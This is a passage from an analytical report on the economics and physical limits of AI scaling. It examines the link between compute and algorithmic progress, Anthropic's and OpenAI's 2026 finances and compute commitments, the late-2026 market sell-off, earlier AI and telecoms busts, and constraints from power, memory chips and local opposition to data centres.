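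A company can also meet the condition and lose money every year. Suppose each dollar spent on compute earns four dollars two years later. If spending grows 3.5-fold each year, it is 12 times as high by the time the revenue arrives, so the revenue covers only a third of it. If spending grew 1.5-fold each year, the revenue would be almost twice the spending.

Expected revenue lets AI companies invest more than they currently earn. In November 2025, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced $50 billion of investment in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, and lenders committed much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. Larger companies guaranteed part of the payments. The lenders for the computing systems release their money in about 16 stages over a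 little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Anthropic can therefore start another round of investment long before the last one has paid for itself.

### Better methods need compute too

Algorithmic efficiency probably depends on spending too, because testing a new method takes compute, though the accounting identity makes the two look independent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and to training that didn't directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

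Some methods also work well only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues, who discuss the paper, use an extreme case to show why this matters. Let *A* be the quality of the methods and *T* the training compute, and suppose that capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because *T* is still 10. Raising *T* to 20 as well takes capability to 400. In this case, much better methods would be worth little until the company bought the chips to use them.

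But the same paper notes that researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large scale because they knew compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for methods that need less. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. The answer matters a great deal for AI systems that do research, since they add labour much more easily than they add chips.

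### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the case where better methods depend entirely on experiments. In their model, new ideas get harder to find as methods improve, so research needs exponentially growing compute to keep efficiency improving at a steady rate. The growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Slower spending on chips therefore reduces effective compute in two ways: training runs are smaller, and fewer or smaller experiments slow the gains in efficiency.

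If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, and if time horizons are a power of effective compute, the result is simple:

growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute

Here *c* is a constant, and growth rates are logarithmic, so compute that quadruples each year grows twice as fast as compute that doubles. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the horizon would take twice as long to double.

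Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained with the same methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, the researchers found that a single slope for compute explained about 91 per cent of the remaining variation in time horizons. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Correcting for how well each model's size was balanced against its training data raised the figure to about 95 per cent. The researchers don't regard the result as decisive because it comes from only two families.

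They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI with a 50 per cent time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown. The lengths of the delays are more useful than the dates, which are probably too late because they assume a seven-month doubling time and METR's more recent estimates are much shorter.

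Such a slowdown could come once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so OpenAI has taken a growing share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 per cent and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. Soon after that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's total.

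Suppose that a leading company's compute growth then falls from four times a year to 2.5 times, the rate at which new chip capacity is growing now. Under the proportional rule, a doubling time of four months would become six months. AI would then take 42 months instead of 28 to go from one-hour tasks to three-week tasks. Epoch AI doesn't expect a sudden stop, because even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and the chips would keep improving.

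Recent evidence counts against a strict version of the rule. The best ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, yet Epoch AI finds no matching jump in the growth of training compute. METR likewise ruled out a faster build-up of training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. New methods can evidently speed up progress on their own, at least for a time. This could continue if AI improved its own methods so quickly that the shortage of experimental compute stopped mattering, an important possibility that Whitfill and colleagues exclude. Without that, or another advance as large as reasoning, a sustained slowdown in compute would probably give societies years longer to plan for the most demanding milestones and months longer for the nearest ones.

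## Can revenue and outside finance keep up with the spending?

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a US company must file before selling shares to the public. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025.

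The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 at about $9 billion. That was about twice its revenue for the whole year, so a run rate can overstate what a company took in that year.

When a company grows this fast, its run rate is also a poor guide to the following year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its run rate at the start of the year. Even the company's most optimistic plan in October 2025 was for a run rate of $26 billion in 2026, according to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025). The actual run rate was $81 billion by 31 October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

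### Why Anthropic lost $80.7 billion on paper

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, including a $72.4 billion charge for convertible notes and similar instruments. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) explains that Amazon, Google and other backers had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, a kind of debt that later turns into shares. For example, if a company owes $1 billion in notes that will become a fixed number of shares, and its share price triples, the notes are worth about $3 billion. The company then has to record a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out no money. Business Today is therefore wrong to attribute Anthropic's loss largely to computing costs.

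Anthropic's operating loss, which counts only the costs of running the business, fell to $693 million from $2.1 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Computing, the largest cost, fell from 201 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent in the first half of 2026, The Indian Express (2026) reports.

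That improvement partly reversed over the summer. The table shows 2026 by quarter. Its compute costs are calculated from the half-year and nine-month totals and from Anthropic's figure for revenue per dollar of compute.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute costs | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
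| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic normally books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought another $5 billion of computing at short notice and much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The third quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

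Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that these took at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion spent in the first half of the year, while serving paying customers took $2.4 billion. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also paying for marketing and the cut taken by cloud companies that resell its models. Today's models are therefore profitable, and the company spends nearly all of the profit on developing the next ones.

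Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls growth of about this size disappointing by Anthropic's standards. But four such quarters would multiply revenue by 4.6, while Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic could therefore still finance its own growth if revenue kept growing at this rate.

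Anthropic's revenue is less secure than its costs. About 80 per cent of it came from customers who pay by usage, The Indian Express reports, and many of them can cut back at any time. Five customers supplied a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 per cent came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, so enforcing them reduces its revenue.

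### Adding up Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has signed contracts for far more computing than it uses today, and the published totals range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. The public prospectus left the total blank, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), so journalists added up the contracts. Earlier counts came from leaked drafts. Reuters' count from September appears in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, The Wall Street Journal's in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), and Fortune's in UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic gave its own total a week after the prospectus. Anthropic later raised that total slightly.

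| Count | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | 29 September | Deals with six partners in an early draft; about 80% of the money is due whether or not Anthropic uses the computing |
| Over $600 billion | 20 October | A later draft, with another $150 billion under negotiation |
| $542–567 billion | After 26 October | Fortune's count: $417 billion of agreements plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
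| Up to $807 billion | 26–27 October | All the deals named in the public prospectus, including estimates and deals that Anthropic can cancel |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total, without deals that have no fixed dollar amount |
| $900.9 billion | November | The same, updated |

The totals of "over $600 billion" and $807 billion differ mostly because people counted different things. Seven of the deals that Tom's Hardware lists have a stated minimum, maximum or approximate price, and these total $637 billion. The $807 billion figure also includes up to $150 billion of Google-designed chips for delivery from 2028 and $20 billion of chips from AMD.

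Anthropic's own total is higher even though it excludes those last two items, so it must include roughly $250 billion of other contracts or count the leases differently. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts the deals without fixed amounts at another $150–175 billion, which brings the commitments to more than $1 trillion.

The total matters less than when the payments fall due and whether Anthropic can cancel them. About half of the $900.9 billion falls due after 2030. Of the rest, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, then an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. It can cancel its agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it can cancel the Google, Amazon and Broadcom contracts only if the other side breaks them.

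Anthropic can probably survive a bad year or two, but it has bought computing capacity on the assumption that revenue will keep growing. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before it went public, and the share sale added about $105 billion. As a rough stress test, suppose revenue stays at $81 billion a year, costs other than computing stay at their third-quarter level (excluding the donation charge), and the commitments cover all of its computing. Anthropic would then spend about $204 billion more than it earned by the end of 2030, slightly less than the $237 billion it has. If revenue fell by a quarter and stayed there, the money would run out in the first half of 2030.

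PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. Reaching that from $81 billion would take growth of about 45 to 55 per cent a year, far below the current rate. However, if revenue grows by only half each year, Anthropic can't keep multiplying its training costs by 3.5 each year unless outsiders pay an ever larger share. It could therefore grow fast enough to justify its valuation and still have to slow the growth of its computing a great deal.

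### OpenAI's sales stall

OpenAI is in a weaker position. It ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal target for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times (2026). Annualised revenue here combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. OpenAI also loses far more money than Anthropic, and it has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, an average of more than $180 billion a year.

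OpenAI's average annual payments are 3.7 times its current annualised revenue. Anthropic's average annual payments up to 2030 are 1.3 times its annualised revenue. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would cover about nine months of payments at the average rate, though its early payments are probably smaller.

The $50 billion conflicts with a 29 September Axios report, which cited unnamed sources and put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in November that the company had ended September with close to $50 billion. Companies define these measures differently, but that is unlikely to explain a $20 billion gap. World Journal's *OpenAI營收踩煞車 AI股反彈踢鐵板 7,500億美元採購承諾牽動供應鏈* gives $70 billion as OpenAI's year-end target, so somebody may have mistaken the target for the result. Friar's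 figure is the better evidence because she gave it on the record and it fits the $40 billion reported in August.

The people who spoke to the Journal blamed much of the stall on GPT-6.2. The launch of GPT-6 in September had brought a surge in sales, but users liked GPT-6.2 less. If these people are right, one disappointing model can halt a leading company's growth within weeks. That gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep improving its models, but it also makes long contracts dangerous, because OpenAI has to keep paying after a bad release.

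Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI has recovered from a setback before. In April, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Row Hits Chip Stocks* reported that the company had missed several revenue targets and that Friar had warned colleagues it might struggle to pay for future computing contracts. OpenAI's growth accelerated in the third quarter.

### Cheaper models and customers' profits

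A developer can gain users and still lose revenue if prices fall. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices on some models. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5. After such a cut, customers must run two-thirds more tasks for revenue to stay the same. Anthropic says the newer model is also cheaper to run, which protected its margins.

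Competitors with lower costs are a harder problem. Anyone can download and run an open model, so its developer can't charge much for it. Fogelson and colleagues found that such models often match expensive ones within a year. Chinese companies release many of them. Shares in MiniMax, a Chinese developer, rose almost 50 per cent in early December after it released a well-reviewed model. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, treats the share of the market that will go to merely "good enough" models as very uncertain.

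A frontier developer can escape this competition only where customers will pay extra for the best model available, and only until cheaper models catch up. The threat of cheaper models pushes companies to develop new ones quickly, but it also shortens the time each model has to earn back its cost.

In the end, customers have to gain more from AI than they pay for it. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine out of ten executives reported no effect on productivity, which suggests that most companies had not yet seen such a gain.

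Anthropic's customers nonetheless act as if AI is very valuable to them. The Indian Express reports that a group of customers that spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spends about $900. These customers may be the companies that benefit most, and others may need time to reorganise their work before they see profits. Some customers may be spending before they see results because they fear falling behind. They would probably cut back in a recession, and most of Anthropic's contracts would let them.

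### Who pays for the data centres

The hyperscalers pay for much of the building. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts planned capital expenditure for 2026 at a total of $828 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which owns xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic together have a revenue run rate of about $130 billion, less than a sixth of that total. The comparison is rough because the buildings and chips last for years and also serve other businesses, such as advertising and ordinary cloud computing.

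Forecasts for 2027 differ partly because they cover different things. Evercore and Bank of America expect AI-related capital expenditure to reach $1 trillion, without limiting it to a fixed list of companies. The Indian broker JM Financial expects the four largest American cloud companies to spend $935 billion, up 28 per cent from about $730 billion in 2026, according to NDTV Profit (2026). The investment bank Jefferies puts analysts' average forecast for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at $1.04 trillion but doubts that they will spend that much, according to ANI (2026). Neither of the last two figures includes SpaceX, so the $105 billion difference between them is a real disagreement.

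All these forecasts imply that spending growth will slow. The four companies spent $202 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 108 per cent more than a year earlier. The JM Financial forecast is only 16 per cent above that quarter's annualised rate of $808 billion. If spending grows 28 per cent and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, roughly the recent trend in AI chips, the computing power added each year would grow 1.9-fold, compared with about 2.5-fold recently. Investment could therefore set another record in 2027 even as the growth of computing power slows.

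Even the largest companies are running short of spare cash. In the third quarter, capital expenditure was higher than cash from operations at all five companies on Quiroz-Gutierrez's list except Microsoft. Companies in this position have to use their savings, borrow, sell shares or spend less.

Borrowing has become more expensive, especially for neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing. On 25 November the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 was almost 18 per cent, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The cost of insuring against a default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX or CoreWeave reached a record. Repaying a five-year loan for chips in equal instalments costs about 35 per cent more at 18 per cent interest than at 6 per cent. Higher yields could make CoreWeave's next data centre unprofitable, though they don't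 change what it pays on bonds it has already sold.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

Some of the money comes from the companies that sell the chips. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia's stakes in private companies rose to $47.9 billion in a year, and that it has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases. Nvidia also agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's February funding round, and OpenAI agreed to use Nvidia systems that draw five gigawatts of power. Similarly, Anthropic will pay Broadcom about $161 billion in equipment leases and could borrow up to $42 billion from it by issuing notes.

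In circular financing, a supplier invests in a developer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's chips. The supplier's sales and share price rise, so it can afford to invest more. If outside investors lose confidence, the same links work in reverse. For example, if OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, Nvidia would lose sales and might have to pay on its guarantees at the same time.

Such deals can be legitimate, since a supplier may know better than a bank how strong demand is, and a guarantee can get a useful data centre built sooner. Their size also matters. Suppliers and other strategic investors put $26 billion into Anthropic when it went public, which covers about 37 per cent of its computing commitments for the next year and is much less than it receives from customers. Anthropic could manage without that money. OpenAI, with larger losses and guarantees of up to $105 billion, seems to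 depend more on its suppliers' confidence.

### The sell-off from October to December

Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion in early October. Investors were already worried about the neoclouds' debts, and the worry spread when the largest technology companies reported their spending at the end of the month. On 30 October the Nasdaq index fell 2.9 per cent, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections then raised the prospect of tougher rules on AI and data centres.

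November was worse. CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává* reports that the Nasdaq had its worst November since 2008 and that Nvidia's shares lost 25.5 per cent. A scandal at Nvidia added to the fall. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November and returned 11 days later. By 27 November the index of American chipmakers was 40 per cent below its peak for the year, and South Korea's main index, which depends heavily on memory chips, was down 48.5 per cent. The S&P 500, which covers large American companies of all kinds, was down only 8.1 per cent.

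Anthropic carried out the largest share offering on record. On 18 November it announced that it had sold shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). About $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The offering and the $26 billion sale to strategic investors together raised more than $107 billion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Investors had asked for several times as many shares as were offered.

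A week later the shares were trading well below $83, but by 3 December they were 45 per cent above that price. The next day, as investors reacted to the news about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each fell by 7 to 8 per cent during morning trading in New York, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*. CoreWeave fell 11 per cent. OpenAI was by then trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier seeking at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

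Jefferies read the early part of the sell-off as a sign that AI investment "may have peaked, or at least commenced a mid-cycle correction", citing rising borrowing costs and doubts about returns. JM Financial disagreed about the cause, arguing on 27 November that investors were valuing shares lower because capital had become more expensive, local opposition to data centres had grown and the financing looked riskier, but that the underlying business remained strong. Nvidia's revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, and analysts had raised their forecasts for the chipmaker TSMC.

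Strong earnings at chipmakers are weak evidence against a peak, though, because this quarter's deliveries reflect orders from months ago. Telecoms equipment makers also had excellent sales just before their market collapsed in 2000. OpenAI's flat revenue is more recent evidence, reported a week after JM Financial's note. But it concerns one company with a disappointing model, and Anthropic's run rate grew by $10 billion in October alone.

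So far, JM Financial's explanation fits somewhat better, because spending plans remain high and Anthropic found buyers for $107 billion of shares. The clearest test will come in late January 2027, when the hyperscalers report their results and announce their first spending plans for the year. If two or three of them cut their plans, that would favour Jefferies' explanation. The sell-off could also cause the fall in investment that investors fear, since a company that can no longer borrow cheaply has to build less even if its customers want more.

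### Earlier busts

AI has lost much of its funding twice. In the 1970s, after years of unmet promises, the British and American governments cut much of their support for the field. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. These programs were expensive to maintain, and the market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines matched their performance. Investors didn't return to AI on a large scale until the 2010s.

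Research continued during these "AI winters", but progress slowed greatly. Some companies kept their expert systems, and by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques. A few researchers kept working on neural networks with little money, and today's models descend from the methods they developed, which later researchers could use once they had enough data and computing power.

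The telecoms bust is closer to the present case because private investors paid for a huge building programme. In the late 1990s, American network companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre, and many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days when it was doubling about once a year. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their products. When investors stopped funding the weaker network companies, those customers couldn't pay, and the equipment makers lost both sales and the money they had lent.

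The Nasdaq fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to regain its peak. Investment by American telecoms companies roughly halved within three years. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, but their networks kept running under new owners, and internet traffic kept growing. Most of the new fibre lay unused for years. The boom ruined many of the people who financed it, but users benefited later, when the fibre made bandwidth cheap for services such as YouTube, which started in 2005.

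AI differs from telecoms in two ways. Much of the fibre was not needed when it was laid, whereas AI companies are short of computing power, and Anthropic paid extra for more of it in the third quarter of 2026. This shortage makes a collapse from overbuilding less likely for now. But fibre stays useful for decades, while AI chips age quickly. If computing power per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, a new chip will offer more than five times as much computing power per dollar as a five-year-old one. A long pause in investment would therefore leave AI developers with ageing equipment, although the buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer.

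The AI winters began because the technology disappointed, while the telecoms bust happened because companies built too much of something useful. If the AI boom ends, it is more likely to end like the telecoms boom, since customers already pay large sums for existing models. People would keep using AI, and developers would keep improving it with the equipment they had.

### What a fall in investment would do to progress

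When investment falls, companies add fewer chips but can keep running the ones they have. Suppose the computing power bought each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, so the latest year's purchases make up 60 per cent of all the computing power in use. Suppose also that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power every year and that no chips wear out. The table shows the world's AI computing power in three cases, starting from 1. The last column shows what follows from the proportional rule from Whitfill and colleagues, with a four-month doubling time when compute grows fourfold a year, if each developer keeps the same share of the total.

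| Spending on new chips | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Doubling time of the time horizon in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows fast enough to keep purchases of computing power rising 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 | 6 months |
| Stays flat | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 13 months |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 16 months |

Even if spending halved, the world's AI computing power would almost triple in three years. Progress would continue at perhaps a third to a half of the speed it would have otherwise. This estimate probably overstates the slowdown, because better methods have recently raised capabilities without a matching increase in computing power. But the slowdown could also be larger, because old chips fail and a severe bust could cut spending by more than half.

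Spending cuts would also take time to have an effect. Companies have already ordered much of the capacity they will receive in 2027, and data centres now under construction will open over the next two years. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon for computing whether or not it uses it, which gives it a strong incentive to do so. Cuts announced in January 2027 would probably have little effect on computing power before 2028, and would affect the models on sale even later because training takes months.

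The delay could be shorter if the companies that supply computing can't raise money. The Standard reports that Anthropic warned its partners might fail to raise the money to buy chips for it. A neocloud that can't refinance its debt may also abandon a half-finished site. A developer short of cash could also move computing from research to paying customers almost at once. Anthropic, for example, uses about two-thirds of its computing for research, training and internal work, so it could move a lot. But a developer that did this for long would fall behind its rivals and lose the customers it was trying to serve.

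A bust could reduce revenue as well. Jefferies estimates that AI-related investment accounted for 67 per cent of American economic growth in the year to September 2026. If that investment fell, a recession could follow, and companies that have not yet profited from AI might cut their spending on it.

Lenders and investors will probably withdraw from some companies more than others. In November 2026 Anthropic could raise more than $100 billion while CoreWeave faced yields of almost 18 per cent on its debt. Progress at the frontier depends mainly on the best-funded developers, which could rent or buy weaker rivals' data centres cheaply. A moderate fall in funding might therefore close several companies without much slowing the improvement of the best models. That improvement would slow substantially only if investors lost confidence in the leading developers or the hyperscalers cut their own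 data-centre construction.

Societies shouldn't count on a market crash to delay the capabilities expected in 2027, because most of the computing power needed to develop them is already running or on order. But a crash that began in 2027 and lasted several years could delay capabilities expected around 2030 by a year or more.

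## What could slow progress even if the money keeps coming?

A well-funded developer still needs electricity, chips, data and somewhere to build. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated how large a training run each of these would allow by 2030. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be reached by 2030.

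| Limit | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest training run, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 500–15,000 |
| Power at linked sites across the US | 2–45 gigawatts | 1,000–100,000 |
| Chips | 20–400 million (in H100 equivalents) | 5,000–250,000 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 3,000–10 million |
| Delays inside the computer system | Some steps must wait for earlier ones to finish | 150,000–5 million |

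Every limit leaves room for the 10,000-fold training run, though a single site could power it only near the top of the range estimated for it. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. In its 2025 report *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch still thought scaling would probably continue to 2030. Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer, commissioned that report.

### Electric power and grid connections

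Epoch AI estimated that the 2030 training run would need about 6 gigawatts. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model trained on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But chips would be four times as efficient, a simpler number format would halve the energy per calculation, and the run would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's.

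In 2024 that looked achievable for the largest developer. Epoch AI expected American data centre capacity to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with about 8 gigawatts available for the biggest training run. Construction now looks faster than forecast. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that Texas alone has 25 gigawatts of projects under construction, half the growth Epoch AI expected for the whole country.

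The grid is harder to expand. In 2024 a gas or solar plant took less than two years to build, but a transformer could take two years to arrive, a new plant waited about five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line took about ten years. By August 2026, large users had asked to draw 474 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). About 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres. The total is more than five times the grid's record demand and roughly equal to average US generation in 2023. Most of these projects will probably never be built, since Modo Energy counts only about 120 gigawatts at any stage of development.

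Paying more helps a great deal with electricity. Epoch AI calculated that even if developers had to pay for every new power plant, power would cost only about 40 per cent as much as the chips in 2030. A company with billions of dollars' worth of idle chips can therefore afford to build a gas plant on its own site and avoid the queue for a grid connection. Buildings still take time to finish, though. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in late 2025 that he might have chips he couldn't plug in because he lacked finished buildings (quoted by the investor Tunguz in *What if we run out of capacity*).

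### Chips and memory

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. To generate each token, the processor has to read much of the model and its record of the task from memory, so memory often limits how fast the model can work. The effect is greatest for agents, which keep long records. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's newest chips then in use could together produce 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000.

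In March 2026 the chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, the leading maker of this memory, said the industry's supply of silicon wafers was more than 20 per cent short of demand. He expected adding wafer capacity to take at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*, 2026). Samsung and Micron expect new plants to start producing in 2028. SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year for supply (Knight, *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027*).

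SK Hynix repeated in October that the memory shortage could last through 2030. The company benefits if customers believe this, but long-term contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62 billion on $78 billion of revenue in one quarter. It plans to spend at least $30 billion on new capacity in all of 2026, about half of that quarter's profit. Memory makers have good reason to be careful about expanding, because prices collapsed as recently as early 2023 and new factories could open just as demand falls.

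High prices can redirect existing memory to AI within months, but they can't create much new memory before 2028. Manufacturers have already moved production from ordinary memory to the kind AI chips use. The research firm Gartner expected memory and storage prices to rise 130 per cent by the end of 2026, and PC shipments to fall 10 per cent that year. AI companies can outbid phone and laptop makers, so the shortage hurts those makers first.

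Chip production has so far kept up with Epoch AI's 2024 forecast that the number of AI processors would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. If each processor also becomes 1.4 times as powerful every year, total computing power grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 a year. The recent growth factor of about 2.5 is near the top of that range. Shipments of Google's AI chips are growing even faster, at least for now. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, their manufacturer, Broadcom, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

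Epoch AI's 2030 training run needs almost 20 million H100 equivalents. The largest data centre today has 1.5 million. If the largest data centre's capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 20 million around the end of 2028. If it doubles every nine months, as new chip capacity has recently, it will reach 20 million in mid-2029. The memory shortage would have to slow construction considerably more than that to prevent the 2030 run.

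A shortage of computing power may limit service to customers before it limits training. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, more slowly than demand for tokens. It expects a shortage to make the best models more expensive and push many users to smaller ones. Developers would then have to choose more often between using their chips to earn money and using them for research.

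### Permission to build

Local opposition was already delaying data centres before 2026. Opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects between March and June 2025, according to a count described in Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). The same researchers had counted $64 billion from May 2024 to March 2025. Part of the increase may reflect more projects and more press coverage, and nine of the 17 projects in the later count were delayed, not blocked.

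On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40, according to the full count in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Over the whole year, the election site Ballotpedia had counted 46 of 47 decisions in favour of limits, as cited in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026).

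Most of these votes were not outright bans, despite headlines such as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). That article identifies at least six places that voted for a ban. Several other measures apply only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited period such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects already approved. But a 25-megawatt cap rules out frontier training, since even the computer system that trained Llama in 2024 would have exceeded it.

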